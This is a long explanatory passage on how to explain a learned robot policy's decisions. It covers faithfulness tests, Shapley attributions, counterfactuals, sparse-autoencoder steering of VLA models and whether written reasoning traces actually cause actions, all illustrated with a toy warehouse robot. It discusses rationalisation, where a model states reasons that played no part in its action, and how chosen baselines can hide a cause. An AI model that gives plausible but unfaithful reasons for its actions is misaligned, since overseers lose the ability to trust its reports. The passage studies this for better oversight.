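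A better test is to change the stated reason and see whether the action changes. For "worker close ahead", the tester lowers the closeness from 0.8 to 0.4 and leaves everything else alone. The score falls to 0.55 and the robot drives on, so closeness did matter. If the screen had given the robot's speed as the reason, cutting the speed from 0.5 to 0.1 would have shown that this was wrong, because the score would still be 0.63 and the robot would still stop.

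The other half of the test keeps the stated reason and removes everything else. Closeness alone contributes 0.40, which isn't enough for a stop, so "worker close ahead" fails this half, though it passes the first. Closeness and the vest together contribute 0.60, which is enough, so "worker in a vest close ahead" passes both halves and would be a faithful explanation to show on the screen.

On a real robot, the same test is much messier. An engineer would have to paint the vest out of the camera images, and the policy might react to the odd-looking patch instead of the missing vest. Another approach is to change values inside the network. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) did this with language models and found that more plausible explanations also tended to be more faithful, but the sample was small and another language model graded the plausibility. *Faithfulness vs.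 Plausibility* (2024) is more pessimistic and argues that the way developers train language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. A robot maker that advertises faithful explanations should therefore have to state which test it used and in what situations.

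Some designers may not want faithful explanations. Miller notes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a more convincing explanation could serve better than a more likely one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue, partly because the incentives of the system and its user then diverge. A manufacturer facing a lawsuit, for example, would have an interest in explanations that sound good.

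### Awkward cases

Sometimes a robot does the right thing for a bad reason, as the toy robot does when it stops for a close worker only because of his vest. A safety expert grading explanations would probably rate "a worker was close" above the more accurate explanation, which mentions the vest, because closeness is a good reason to stop. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against grading explanations by human answers because people's views of what the system should do influence the grades. Here, only the explanation that mentions the vest reveals the fault in the policy.

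A faithful account can also be too long to use. A printout of every multiplication a VLA performed before a stop would be complete but unreadable. Any shorter account is an approximation, so, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, it will be wrong for some inputs. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that researchers have had to sacrifice completeness, and even realism, to make their explanations readable. Narrowing the question helps, because a short answer to "Why him and not the other man?" can be entirely true of those two cases without approximating the rest of the policy.

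The intervention test gives the wrong answer when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose that closeness and speed are both 0.8 and the worker wears a vest, so the score is 0.84 and the robot stops. Without the vest, the score is 0.64 and the robot still stops. With the vest but with speed cut to 0.1, the score is 0.63 and it stops again. Changing one thing at a time suggests that neither mattered, but with both changes the score is 0.43 and the robot drives on. A definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which Miller summarises, lets a cause be a set of facts, as long as none of them is superfluous. Speed and the vest together are then a cause of the stop. To find such causes, a tester has to try combinations of changes, and their number grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

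The order of events can also matter. Suppose the conventional safety software halts the robot half a second before the learned policy would have. In a rerun with the safety software switched off, the learned policy still stops the robot, which wrongly suggests that the safety software did not cause the original stop. Only a record with accurate times shows which acted first.

### Whether a learned policy has reasons

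Most people would probably say that the robot "stopped to avoid hitting him", but nothing in the toy formula represents a collision. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller cites, distinguishes two meanings of "why". People who ask why planets are round want to know how they came to be round, but people who ask why ball bearings are round want to know what the roundness is for. The vest explains how the stop came about, whereas "to avoid hitting him" gives its purpose, and philosophers disagree about whether that purpose can be the robot's own.

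For some robots, it is easy to say what counts as an explanation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that certain agents have beliefs, desires and intentions written explicitly into their code, where an engineer can look them up. A learned policy has no explicit beliefs, desires or intentions to look up.

Those who would still ascribe reasons to a robot often start from Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals in order to predict it. Dennett counts any system that people can usefully and extensively predict this way as an intentional system. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, concedes that many people will think this leaves too much to the observer. He asks instead whether there are good explanatory reasons to view the system as an agent. He answers the objection that a network is only arithmetic by noting that humans consist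 of mindless cells, so mindless parts can't rule out agency. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, also think that a system's own reasons can explain its outputs, but they start from how well such systems work for us. Zerilli claims more modestly that an account in terms of beliefs and goals is often enough to judge whether an automated decision was justified, provided the account tracks what the system does, because people usually explain even official decisions in those terms.

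Behaviour can provide some evidence of a goal. Miller reports the psychologist Fritz Heider's idea that someone with a goal will try another way when the first one fails. Romeo would climb a wall to reach Juliet, but iron filings drawn towards a magnet stop when a wall blocks them. *Towards Responsible AI* proposes a numerical measure, which compares the probability that the robot's policy brings about some state of affairs with the highest probability any policy could achieve. If the best possible policy avoided collisions in 99% of runs and the robot managed 97%, this would be evidence that it aims to avoid them.

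In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff rejects the idea that explanation methods reveal a model's reasons, and names Zerilli and Baum among those who defend this idea. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the intentional stance is a practical strategy and that behaviour that invites it is not evidence of real intentions. People adopt this stance readily. In a 1944 experiment, viewers of a film of two triangles and a circle moving around attributed intentions and emotions to the shapes.

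*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that different combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which combination a system has. When a dog is near unattended food, we know what it wants and can work out what it believes. With an AI system, we often know neither its goals nor its beliefs. The toy robot behaves somewhat as if it wanted to protect people but believed that only those wearing vests were people. It also behaves somewhat as if it wanted to protect vests.

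Others object that a system is not an agent merely because treating it as one yields useful predictions. *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025) suggests that current AI systems lack the human power to either do something or refrain, and compares them to a fragile glass, which breaks when struck. List agrees that an agent needs alternatives but thinks it can have them even if its workings are deterministic. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom giving a reason means taking on a commitment. A person who says she stopped because a worker was close has to stop next time, explain the exception or withdraw the reason. The toy robot displays the same words and then drives past the next worker, though a court could still hold its manufacturer to those words.

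We can judge whether a particular explanation is true without settling much of this dispute. "It stopped to avoid hitting him" implies that the robot would also have stopped for him without the vest. It wouldn't have, so the explanation is false whichever side is right about machine reasons. If a better policy stopped for everybody, including people crouching or carrying boxes, an operator could rely on the stated purpose whether or not the network represents it.

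An engineer needs more than that. Someone who knows only that the robot "was trying to pick up the bowl" can't tell whether the gripper closed short because the robot misjudged the bowl's position or because its timing was off. Zerilli accepts that some cases call for deeper explanations than the intentional stance can offer. The philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to look for a system's goals and beliefs inside the network itself, and *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) proposes a first step towards this. Chalmers concedes that no broad and reliable technique for finding such goals and beliefs exists yet.

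## Explanations computed from the robot's policy

Engineers can compute explanations for a policy that was not designed for people to read. Most methods vary the network's inputs and observe how its outputs change to infer what mattered, without examining the network's internals. Newer methods search the network's internal values for quantities that a person could name. All of these explanations are post hoc, meaning they are computed after the fact, and none relies on what the robot writes about itself. Even for the toy robot, they can differ about the same stop without any of them being wrong.

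### Dividing the credit among the inputs

An attribution method scores how much each input contributed to one decision. Someone must first choose a single number to explain and a baseline, the input that stands for "nothing there".

When the robot stopped for the worker in the vest, closeness was 0.8, speed was 0.5 and the score was 0.75. If we are explaining the score, and the baseline sets all three inputs to zero, the contributions are the three products in the formula: 0.40 for closeness, 0.15 for speed and 0.20 for the vest. Closeness therefore accounts for more than half of the score.

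But the robot's action depends only on whether the score reaches 0.58. To explain the decision itself, we count stopping as 1 and driving on as 0. Because the outcome is all or nothing, the formula no longer shows how to split the credit among the inputs. The usual solution is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a payoff among the members of a team. The method starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to their real values one at a time. The input whose switch makes the robot stop gets the credit for that round. The method repeats this for every possible order and averages each input's credit.

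The three inputs can be switched on in six orders. The robot stops as soon as closeness and the vest are both on, because 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. It never stops earlier, because closeness and speed together reach only 0.55. Whichever of closeness and the vest is switched on later therefore triggers the stop, and each is later in three of the six orders. The Shapley values are 0.5 for closeness, 0.5 for the vest and 0 for speed, although speed contributed a fifth of the score.

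A different baseline changes the answer again. An empty aisle with a parked robot is an odd baseline, and an investigator might prefer to compare the stop with a case where the same worker stands further away, at a closeness of 0.4, or one where he wears no vest. In both cases the score is 0.55 and the robot drives on.

| Number explained | Baseline | Closeness | Speed | Vest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
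| Score | All inputs zero | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Stop or drive on | All inputs zero | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stop or drive on | Same worker, further away | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop or drive on | Same worker, no vest | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline plays the same role as the foil in a why-question, so the attribution depends on the choice of baseline. But readers often see an attribution without its baseline. A manufacturer that wanted to keep the vest out of an accident report could use the more distant worker as the baseline and truthfully state that the vest contributed nothing.

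Camera images make this harder. Three inputs give eight combinations of on and off, 20 inputs give more than a million, and an image has many thousands of pixels. Software therefore groups the pixels into patches and samples only some of the orders. Someone also has to decide whether a "missing" patch should be black, grey or blurred, and the policy may react to the patch's unnatural look rather than to the missing information.

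A saliency map, an alternative that takes less computation, is a heat map over the camera image that marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Many use the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly. The gradient of the toy score is always its three multipliers, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, no matter who is standing in the aisle, so it describes the rule in general but doesn't explain this particular stop. The gradient of the decision is zero for almost every input, because a tiny change hardly ever moves a score across the threshold of 0.58.

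### Changing the input until the action changes

A counterfactual method takes a case and the action someone expected instead. It tries altered inputs, discards those that don't change the action, and returns the smallest remaining change to the input.

The injured worker's score was 0.03 too low. The robot would have stopped if closeness had been 0.86 instead of 0.80, if speed had been 0.6 instead of 0.5, or if he had worn a vest. Which change is smallest depends on how large a change in speed counts as equal to wearing a vest, and no formula determines that. If the method compares the raw numbers, it returns "You should have been standing slightly closer to the robot", which is correct but bad advice. If it considers only the worker's clothing, it returns the vest, and if it considers only what the company controls, it returns the speed. A company that explains a decision with a counterfactual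 can therefore choose, to some extent, whose behaviour looks like the problem.

The instruction is the easiest of a VLA's inputs to change, because the scene can stay the same. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, changed the instructions given to five VLAs in simulation. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on one set of tasks and from 92.6% to 5.8% on another, with 500 attempts per condition. The drop was larger on the second set because its scenes don't show which task the robot is supposed to do. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction.

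These results suggest that in some scenes the robot would have done much the same thing if its operator had said nothing, or had forbidden it. An operator who sees the robot do what she asked will naturally assume, even in those scenes, that it acted because of her request.

### Simpler copies and chosen episodes

Attributions and counterfactuals explain one decision at a time, but a regulator wants to know about all of them. A surrogate model is one way to describe the policy as a whole. Engineers feed the policy thousands of inputs, record its output for each, and fit a readable model, typically a small decision tree, to the results.

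For the toy robot, a tree might first check for a vest and then apply the closeness threshold that holds at a speed of 0.5, which is 0.46 with a vest and 0.86 without. If all speeds and distances are equally likely and half the workers wear vests, this two-line tree agrees with the real rule about 86% of the time.

The remaining 14% can be dangerous. Suppose the robot creeps at a speed of 0.1 towards a worker in a vest at a closeness of 0.5. The tree predicts a stop, but the policy's score is only 0.48, so the robot drives on. A surrogate explains the policy's actions only where the two agree, so anyone who presents one should report how often they agree and where they don't.

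The sample of inputs matters as much as the tree. If the engineers use recordings from a warehouse where everybody near the robot wore a vest, a tree that never mentions vests will fit just as well, and the regulator will learn nothing about the man without one. For a VLA, the engineers also have to find inputs other than pixels, because a tree that branches on individual pixels is as unreadable as the network. They could measure closeness with a separate sensor and build the tree from that, but the policy may not be using closeness at all. (Running the readable tree *instead of* the policy avoids the mismatch, though it may cost performance.)

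A policy summary, which is less formal, shows people a few episodes chosen to give them a fair idea of how the robot behaves. Randomly chosen episodes would mostly show the toy robot driving through empty aisles. Episodes in which the score came close to 0.58 would be more informative, because they would probably include two workers at the same distance, one with a vest and one without, whom the robot treated differently. A learned policy seldom has such a score. But the training method of Amin and colleagues includes a second network that predicts how many steps remain until success, and an engineer could pick out the moments when the predicted number suddenly rises.

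The viewer still has to work out what the episodes have in common. A summary helps people notice that something is wrong, but someone who sees the robot treat two workers differently may attribute the difference to height, walking speed or luck.

### Tests of attribution methods

Researchers began testing saliency maps seriously in the late 2010s. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) starts from the reasonable idea that an explanation of a trained network should change when the training is undone. One test replaces the network's parameters with random numbers, all at once, progressively through the layers, or one layer at a time, and compares the new map with the old. The other trains a network on data with shuffled labels, so it can't learn the real connection between image and label. If the map barely changes, it can't be revealing what the network learned.

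Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the model's parameters or the training data, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review. Both methods had done well on other measures of quality. Their maps looked good, presumably because they highlighted the edges and objects that people notice in the picture anyway.

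*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of these tests depends on the images used. It instead used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a network to name only one of them, so that the right map was known in advance. Guided backpropagation passed on these images. The 2018 result therefore shows that a sharp, sensible-looking map may contain no information about the network, but not that a method is useless everywhere. A robot maker that relies on such a map should repeat the test on its own policy and camera images.

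Game-playing agents are more like robots, because their actions affect what they see next. Atrey, Clary and Jensen's *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020) examined claims researchers drew from saliency maps of agents playing Atari games. It tested such claims by changing the game and checking whether the agent reacted as the map implied. The paper concludes that saliency maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

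Bilodeau and colleagues' *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) proves a more fundamental limit. A broad class of attribution methods, including those based on Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing when someone uses them to infer how a model will behave. The toy rule helps show why. Speed had a Shapley value of 0 in the stop for the worker in the vest, so someone might conclude that speed doesn't matter much. But if the robot had approached the man without the vest at 0.7 instead of 0.5, his score would have been 0.61 and it would have stopped. The paper recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which is much harder with a robot arm than with the toy rule.

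### Looking inside the network

Most of the methods so far need only a policy's inputs and outputs. Gradient-based saliency maps also use the network's internal layers, but only to score pixels. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tried to work out what a VLA's internal values represent, partly because engineers might be able to adjust a quantity found inside the network.

A VLA begins as a model trained on text, and many directions in its layers still correspond to words, so researchers can list the words most strongly associated with each direction. An early attempt to use this, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, grouped directions whose words related to "slow", "fast", "low" or "high", and strengthened one group at a time while the policy ran. In simulation, the "fast" groups made OpenVLA, an open model, move its hand about 28% further on average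 than the "slow" groups did. On a real UR5 arm, with ten runs per condition, "low" produced the lowest movements and "slow" the slowest, but "high" and "fast" made little difference. The speed results on the real arm were predictions, because the arm carried out only the unmodified actions while the computer calculated what the modified policy would have done.

The sparse autoencoder, which most later studies use, separates quantities that a network has mixed together. Suppose a layer registers three things with only two values. Closeness adds to the first value, speed adds to the second, and a vest adds 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second. An engineer who finds the values 0.6 and 0.8 can't tell whether the network has registered a vest, or a closeness of 0.6 together with a speed of 0.8. A sparse autoencoder favours the interpretation with the fewest components, here the vest alone. This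 relies on an assumption about how networks store information that will sometimes be wrong.

The autoencoder itself is a small second network. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, applied it to π0.5, among other models. From one of π0.5's layers, it takes a list of 2,048 values and computes a strength for each of 2,048 "features". It sets all but the 100 strongest to zero and tries to rebuild the original list from those that remain:

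rebuilt list = strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Training adjusts the directions, and how the autoencoder computes the strengths, until the rebuilt list closely matches the original. Nobody specifies what the features should be, so they have no names at first. To name one, a person looks at the recorded moments when it was strongest and tries to see what they share. Swann and colleagues did this for 120 randomly chosen features and found that 95 of them corresponded to a recognisable event or sight.

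Some features respond to very specific events. One switches on when the robot grasps or places something, so it switches on twice in a task with one object and four times in a task with two. Another marks the transitions between stages of a job, and it switched on 16 times in a recording of a robot moving eight bottles.

### Whether the features control the movement

A feature that is active during every grasp might cause the grasp, or it might accompany it without causing it. To find out which, researchers change the feature while the robot is running. They can steer the robot by adding the feature's direction to the layer's values, or set the feature's strength to zero and see what goes wrong.

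Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. One of their features is normally active when the gripper is directly above an object it is about to pick up. When they kept it active, the robot moved to the object and hovered there without grasping. When they kept a feature for carrying active, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, and in one task it knocked into the basket. Both results fit the names the researchers had given these features, which is good evidence that the names are right. But they tried each feature on only three tasks, and many other features with equally clear names had weak or unpredictable effects.

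Jin and colleagues set single features to zero, again in LIBERO. In OpenVLA, removing a feature that changed at key moments of a task lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, whereas removing a random one had almost no effect. In the part of π0.5 that handles images and language, removing one feature never lowered success by more than about three percentage points on average. In its action expert, the part that generates movements, removing one highly ranked feature usually reduced success from 96.4% to nearly zero. This does not show that each of these features represents success at the task, because removing any component the network relies on heavily can cause failure, whatever that component does.

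Smaller changes are more informative. When Jin and colleagues made one randomly chosen feature in the action expert 1.5 times as strong, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher than usual and still succeeded in all 30 trials. They also tested a real Mobile ALOHA arm, which had to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing a feature in a late layer left the arm further from the target chips, but they could not reliably choose which colour it went to. They kept the changes small because a badly chosen change can make the arm lurch.

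Other groups have had some success on real robots. Grant and colleagues report that in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues changed which object a robot running π0.5 chose and how it gripped. Grant and colleagues also credit Swann and colleagues with a similar result on a real arm, but the March 2026 version of the Swann paper describes steering only in simulation.

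A feature that controls the movement is only part of the explanation, because the list of features is incomplete. One way to check how much is missing is to replace a layer's values with the autoencoder's rebuilt version and let the robot carry on. Jin and colleagues did this in four layers of OpenVLA. The autoencoders captured between 91% and 99.9% of the variation in the values, but success fell from 68.0% to about zero in three of the layers and to 34.8% in the fourth. With the same treatment, π0.5 still had at least 95% success. Grant and colleagues found that π0.5's success also drops, from 89.9% to 3.3%, if the autoencoder works on an average over all the steps of an action chunk. The small remainder that the features miss can evidently contain what the robot needs to act. A set of well-named features may be an incomplete account of the decision, and the usual measure of accuracy won't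 reveal it.

Conversely, information can be present in the network but have little influence. Grant and colleagues used the internal values of every VLA they tested to identify which type of instruction it had received, with over 99% accuracy, even though the robots often behaved the same whatever the instruction was. If an investigator found a clear trace of "worker ahead" in a robot's network, it would prove that the network had registered the worker, but not that this affected the robot's movement.

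### General features and memorised episodes

An explanation such as "it is lining up the gripper with an object" is much more useful if it applies to objects and rooms the robot hasn't seen. Swann and colleagues therefore sorted features into general ones, which respond to the same kind of event across many episodes, and memorised ones, which respond to a particular scene or recording. They labelled 15 features of each kind by hand for each of two datasets, and fitted a formula that classified the rest from statistics such as how many episodes a feature appears in.

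Most features were memorised. In the π0.5 model fine-tuned on LIBERO, 188 of the 7,175 features in the image and language part (2.6%) were general. In the version fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robot arms in many places, 719 of 6,649 (10.8%) were general. In OpenVLA, 42 of 9,389 (0.4%) were general.

These percentages are based on very few labelled examples, and the formula misclassifies some features. For example, it counts a feature for an event that is rare in the data as memorised, however general the feature is. The autoencoders also worked on averages over each moment's image and text, which may have blurred finer features. Swann and colleagues put more weight on the comparison between datasets than on the absolute numbers. That comparison is persuasive evidence that training on more varied recordings produced more general features. *Beyond Task Success*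 (2026) has since used four of their statistics to compare VLAs with another family of robot models.

Behavioural tests also point to memorisation. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark on which moving the objects slightly reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π0.5's to at most 38%. Fine-tuned VLAs usually score over 90% on the original tasks.

To find the cause, they recorded the internal values of π0.5's action expert during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. If the values had represented the task in general terms, the robot should have adapted its movements to the new scene. Instead, it followed the recorded path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. On the same measure, X-VLA scored 99.8% and a version of OpenVLA 96.4%, but Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 scored only 57.0% (and 6.7% on another measure) and the small model SmolVLA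 52.1%.

They repeated the experiment with a real UR10e arm. With the inserted values, the arm did the recorded task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 runs for one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 with the tasks swapped. Without them, it did so in none of 49 runs. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs and closed on empty air or another block.

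Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned VLAs learn movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than its numbers make it seem. The inserted values went into the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, where the network has probably already computed most of the movement. A replay is therefore roughly what one would expect, however well the earlier layers represent the scene. The same arm also reached for the moved object correctly when no values were inserted.

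Features can also help to explain how a robot learned a behaviour, which no study of a single decision can do. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the single direction of an ordinary feature with a small group of directions, because quantities such as the position of a gripper vary in several ways at once and an ordinary autoencoder splits them into fragments. In 60 trials, the researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket while altering its internal values to make it choose another. The robot completed the altered task in 93.3% of trials with the grouped features and 75.0% with ordinary ones, though ordinary features did better on some other measures.

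The same researchers found a feature in π0.5 that becomes active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. They located the moments in the DROID recordings where it was active, and fine-tuned the model again without training on those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training material. They then closed the retrained robot's gripper by hand before it could grasp anything and timed how long it took to reopen. The average rose from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds according to the paper's table, or from 1.89 to 14.25 according to its text. The robot still completed all 20 ordinary trials. Leaving out random moments instead raised the average reopening time only to 4.34 seconds. The timing test used only 15 trials per model, and the conflicting figures make the result less trustworthy, but the effect is large in both versions. A similar search could in principle help the toy robot's engineers find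 the recordings that taught it to respond to vests.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses autoencoders to look for features associated with success and failure in 500 recorded attempts. If such features proved reliable, they could warn an operator before a robot fails, even if nobody could explain why.

### Movement, feedback and time

Researchers developed most of these methods for programs that give one answer to one input, such as a label for a photograph. A robot arm in LIBERO needs seven numbers at every step, six for the movement of the hand and one for the gripper. A policy that produces 50 steps at a time outputs 350 numbers, but an attribution method needs a single number to explain. A map of what influenced the gripper at step 30 may look nothing like one for the sideways movement at step 1. None of the 350 numbers corresponds to "it stopped", so somebody has to define a stop,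 for example as total movement below some limit. The explanation will depend on that definition.

Small changes in movement can also matter without changing the outcome. The robot that lifted its bowl 6.1 cm higher still succeeded every time, so a test that counted only successes would have missed the effect, even though the bowl would have hit a person whose face was 5 cm above its usual path.

A robot's actions also determine what it senses next. This is partly why OpenVLA failed completely when Jin and colleagues rebuilt its internal values. OpenVLA chooses each number in a movement command from 256 fixed options, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and the errors add up as the robot moves. In typical failures, the commanded movements shrank almost to nothing. Since the robot was barely moving, its camera showed nearly the same picture at the next step, and the policy produced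 the same tiny movement again. An explanation of any single step would attribute the movement to the picture, although the robot's own earlier actions had led to that picture.

The toy robot shows how this can hide a cause completely. Suppose it drives at a speed of 0.5 towards a man who is standing still without a vest, and closeness rises by 0.1 every second. At a closeness of 0.8 the score is 0.55 and the robot drives on. At 0.9 the score is 0.60 and it stops. If we apply the counterfactual test at the moment of the stop, the vest appears to make no difference, because with a vest the score would have been 0.80 and the robot would still have stopped.

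If the man wears the vest from the beginning, however, the robot stops four seconds earlier, at a closeness of 0.5. The missing vest explains why the robot came so close, but examining only the final moment cannot reveal this. Attribution likewise credits the stop at 0.9 mostly to closeness, but the man was that close only because the robot had decided to keep driving in each of the previous seconds.

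To find causes like this, someone has to change the input at the start and rerun the whole episode. This is slow but feasible in simulation, where Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 episodes for their study. It is much harder after an accident. An investigator who has the recorded images and the parameters can recompute each decision the robot made. But to find out what would have happened if the robot had slowed down two seconds earlier, she would need a simulator good enough to generate the different images its camera would have recorded.

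## The reasons a robot states for itself

The simplest way to meet the Machinery Regulation's duty to announce planned actions would be to show the operator a VLA's reasoning trace. She would read "A worker is close ahead, so I will stop" and then see the robot stop.

The text explains the stop only if it helped cause the stop, and the way these models learn to write doesn't ensure that it did. Much of the evidence comes from self-driving cars. The Machinery Regulation excludes most cars, but these driving models are also VLAs.

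### How a robot learns to write reasons

Recordings of people steering a robot contain no reasons, so someone has to add them, often using another AI model. To train their robot, Wu and colleagues used Gemini to split each demonstration video into steps and mark when each step ended.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, wanted explanations that gave causes as well as steps. They showed Gemini the view from a car, usually with the car's path over the next six seconds drawn on it in red, plus a chart of its speed. Gemini therefore wrote every reason after seeing what the driver did. It had to explain the driving as a response to the scene, without mentioning the red line or the chart. If the driver had slowed down because of a siren, Gemini would have had no evidence of it and would have had to give a reason based on something in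 the picture.

The robot's model then trains on the text and the movements together. Wu and colleagues give them equal weight:

total error = 0.5 × text error + 0.5 × action error

The text error is small if the model reproduces Gemini's plan, and the action error is small if it reproduces the person's movements. The model can use its written plan when it generates a movement, but it can also rely on the camera image alone, and the sum of the two errors does not penalise this.

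Suppose the toy robot writes "stop" or "drive on" before it acts, and its formula gets a fourth input, which is 1 if it wrote "stop" and 0 otherwise. In the training recordings, the text always matches what the driver did. Training could keep the old rule and give the text a multiplier of 0, or it could give the text a multiplier of 1, set the other three multipliers to 0 and lower the threshold to 0.5. If the old rule fitted the recordings perfectly, both versions do too, but only the second uses the text to decide whether to brake.

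*ARC* (2026), which proposes a training recipe for robot models, notes that a real model can also meet its language objective while still predicting actions from vision. Its remedy is a more structured trace that gives the current state, the cause, the intended effect and the action. After training on such traces, attention to the text rose substantially in the part of the model that generates movements. Attention measures how much a network draws on each part of its input. The increase is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that a different text would have produced a different movement.

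### The right plan and the wrong object

The robot that wrote about soup and took the cream cheese didn't follow its own plan. Wu and colleagues found that this kind of failure was common. In one of their tests on familiar tasks, the written plans were right every time, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out.

Their remedy leaves the model unchanged. Whenever the robot writes a new step, the model generates ten candidate sequences of movements. A simulator runs each one, and GPT-4o judges from images of the result whether it achieves the written step. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

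The table gives success rates in simulation, with 50 attempts at each task, for models that trained on the largest of three datasets.

| Test | Model without written plans | With written plans | With written plans and the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or swapped | 84% | 91% | 98% |
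| New background and camera angle | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned tasks | 16% | 38% | 53% |

The check can only choose among the movements that the model proposes. With the smallest dataset, it made no useful difference on new combinations of tasks (16%, against 18% without it). The simulator was also a copy of the robot's world, so its predictions were about as accurate as possible. A robot in a warehouse would need a digital twin or a learned model of its surroundings, and errors in either would affect the check.

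The check makes the robot's actions depend partly on the text, which training failed to guarantee. If someone changed "pick up the soup" to "pick up the butter", the robot would tend to execute a butter sequence, provided the model had proposed one. But these plans contain only what the robot will do, so they include no reasons that the check could test. Even if a plan included a reason, such as "Stop, because a worker is close ahead", the toy robot would pass the check by stopping, although it stops only because of the vest.

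### What a faithful trace would require

A robot can do exactly what it wrote even if the reason it gave played no part in the action. This is rationalisation, the main subject of Foutter and colleagues' paper. They call reasoning functional if it improves the robot's performance, and treat its faithfulness as a separate question. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the models with written plans did much better on new combinations of tasks, so the plans were apparently functional. But the plans might have helped only by helping the network learn during training, in which case they would be little evidence of how it selects a movement.

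Foutter and colleagues also distinguish mechanistic from behavioural faithfulness. Mechanistic faithfulness concerns what the robot would do if someone changed its text, whereas an observer can assess behavioural faithfulness from the text and the action without changing either. The terms aren't settled, however. In *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) call reasoning "behaviourally" faithful when it reflects the decision process, and use "perceptual" faithfulness to mean that the text describes only what is in the image.

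For a driving model, Foutter and colleagues describe a chain that starts with the observation o, mainly the camera image. The model writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a decision such as "yield" (z₃), and then produces the path a. In a perfectly faithful model, each link depends only on the one before it:

p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

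For the toy robot, the written steps might be "A worker is close ahead", "Driving on could hit him" and "Stop". The image would affect the brakes only through these sentences.

The test for mechanistic faithfulness is to overwrite one of the steps, say step k, with a different text z′:

p(a | do(zₖ = z′), o, earlier steps) = E[ p(a | z₃) ]

The left side is the probability of each action after someone overwrites the step, which "do" denotes. E is an average over the later steps that the model would write after reading z′. If the overwritten step is the decision itself, no later steps remain, and the right side is just p(a | z′). The image o appears only on the left, so the robot must act on the new text even if the image favors the old action. For example, if someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must turn right.

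No usable robot could meet this requirement literally. A car that has decided on "lane keeping" still has to look at the road, because the phrase doesn't specify which way the road bends. A warehouse robot would also be perfectly faithful if it ran into a worker because someone had changed "stop" to "drive on". The formula defines when the text is the whole explanation, but a sensible designer would want the camera to keep some influence on what the robot does.

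Overwriting steps is also impractical for training, according to Foutter and colleagues, so they derive a less demanding test. It checks five pairs for consistency: image and scene description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. Each pair scores 1 if its two parts are consistent and 0 if they aren't. The score for the whole trace is the product of the five, so a single inconsistent pair reduces it to 0.

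The paper then proves that a faithful model always scores 1, assuming a judge who never errs. In a faithful model, each step comes only from the previous one, so its content must be traceable to that step, and neighbouring steps fit together. The path depends on the justification only through the decision, so the path and the justification also fit together. A contradiction between steps therefore shows that a model is unfaithful.

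A consistent trace may still be a rationalisation from beginning to end. Suppose an engineer adds a small program to the toy robot that reads the stop score and displays "A worker is close ahead, so I will stop" whenever the score reaches 0.58. When the robot stops for the worker in the vest, the image, text and action are consistent. But the robot would still stop if the text were overwritten, because the score controls the brakes.

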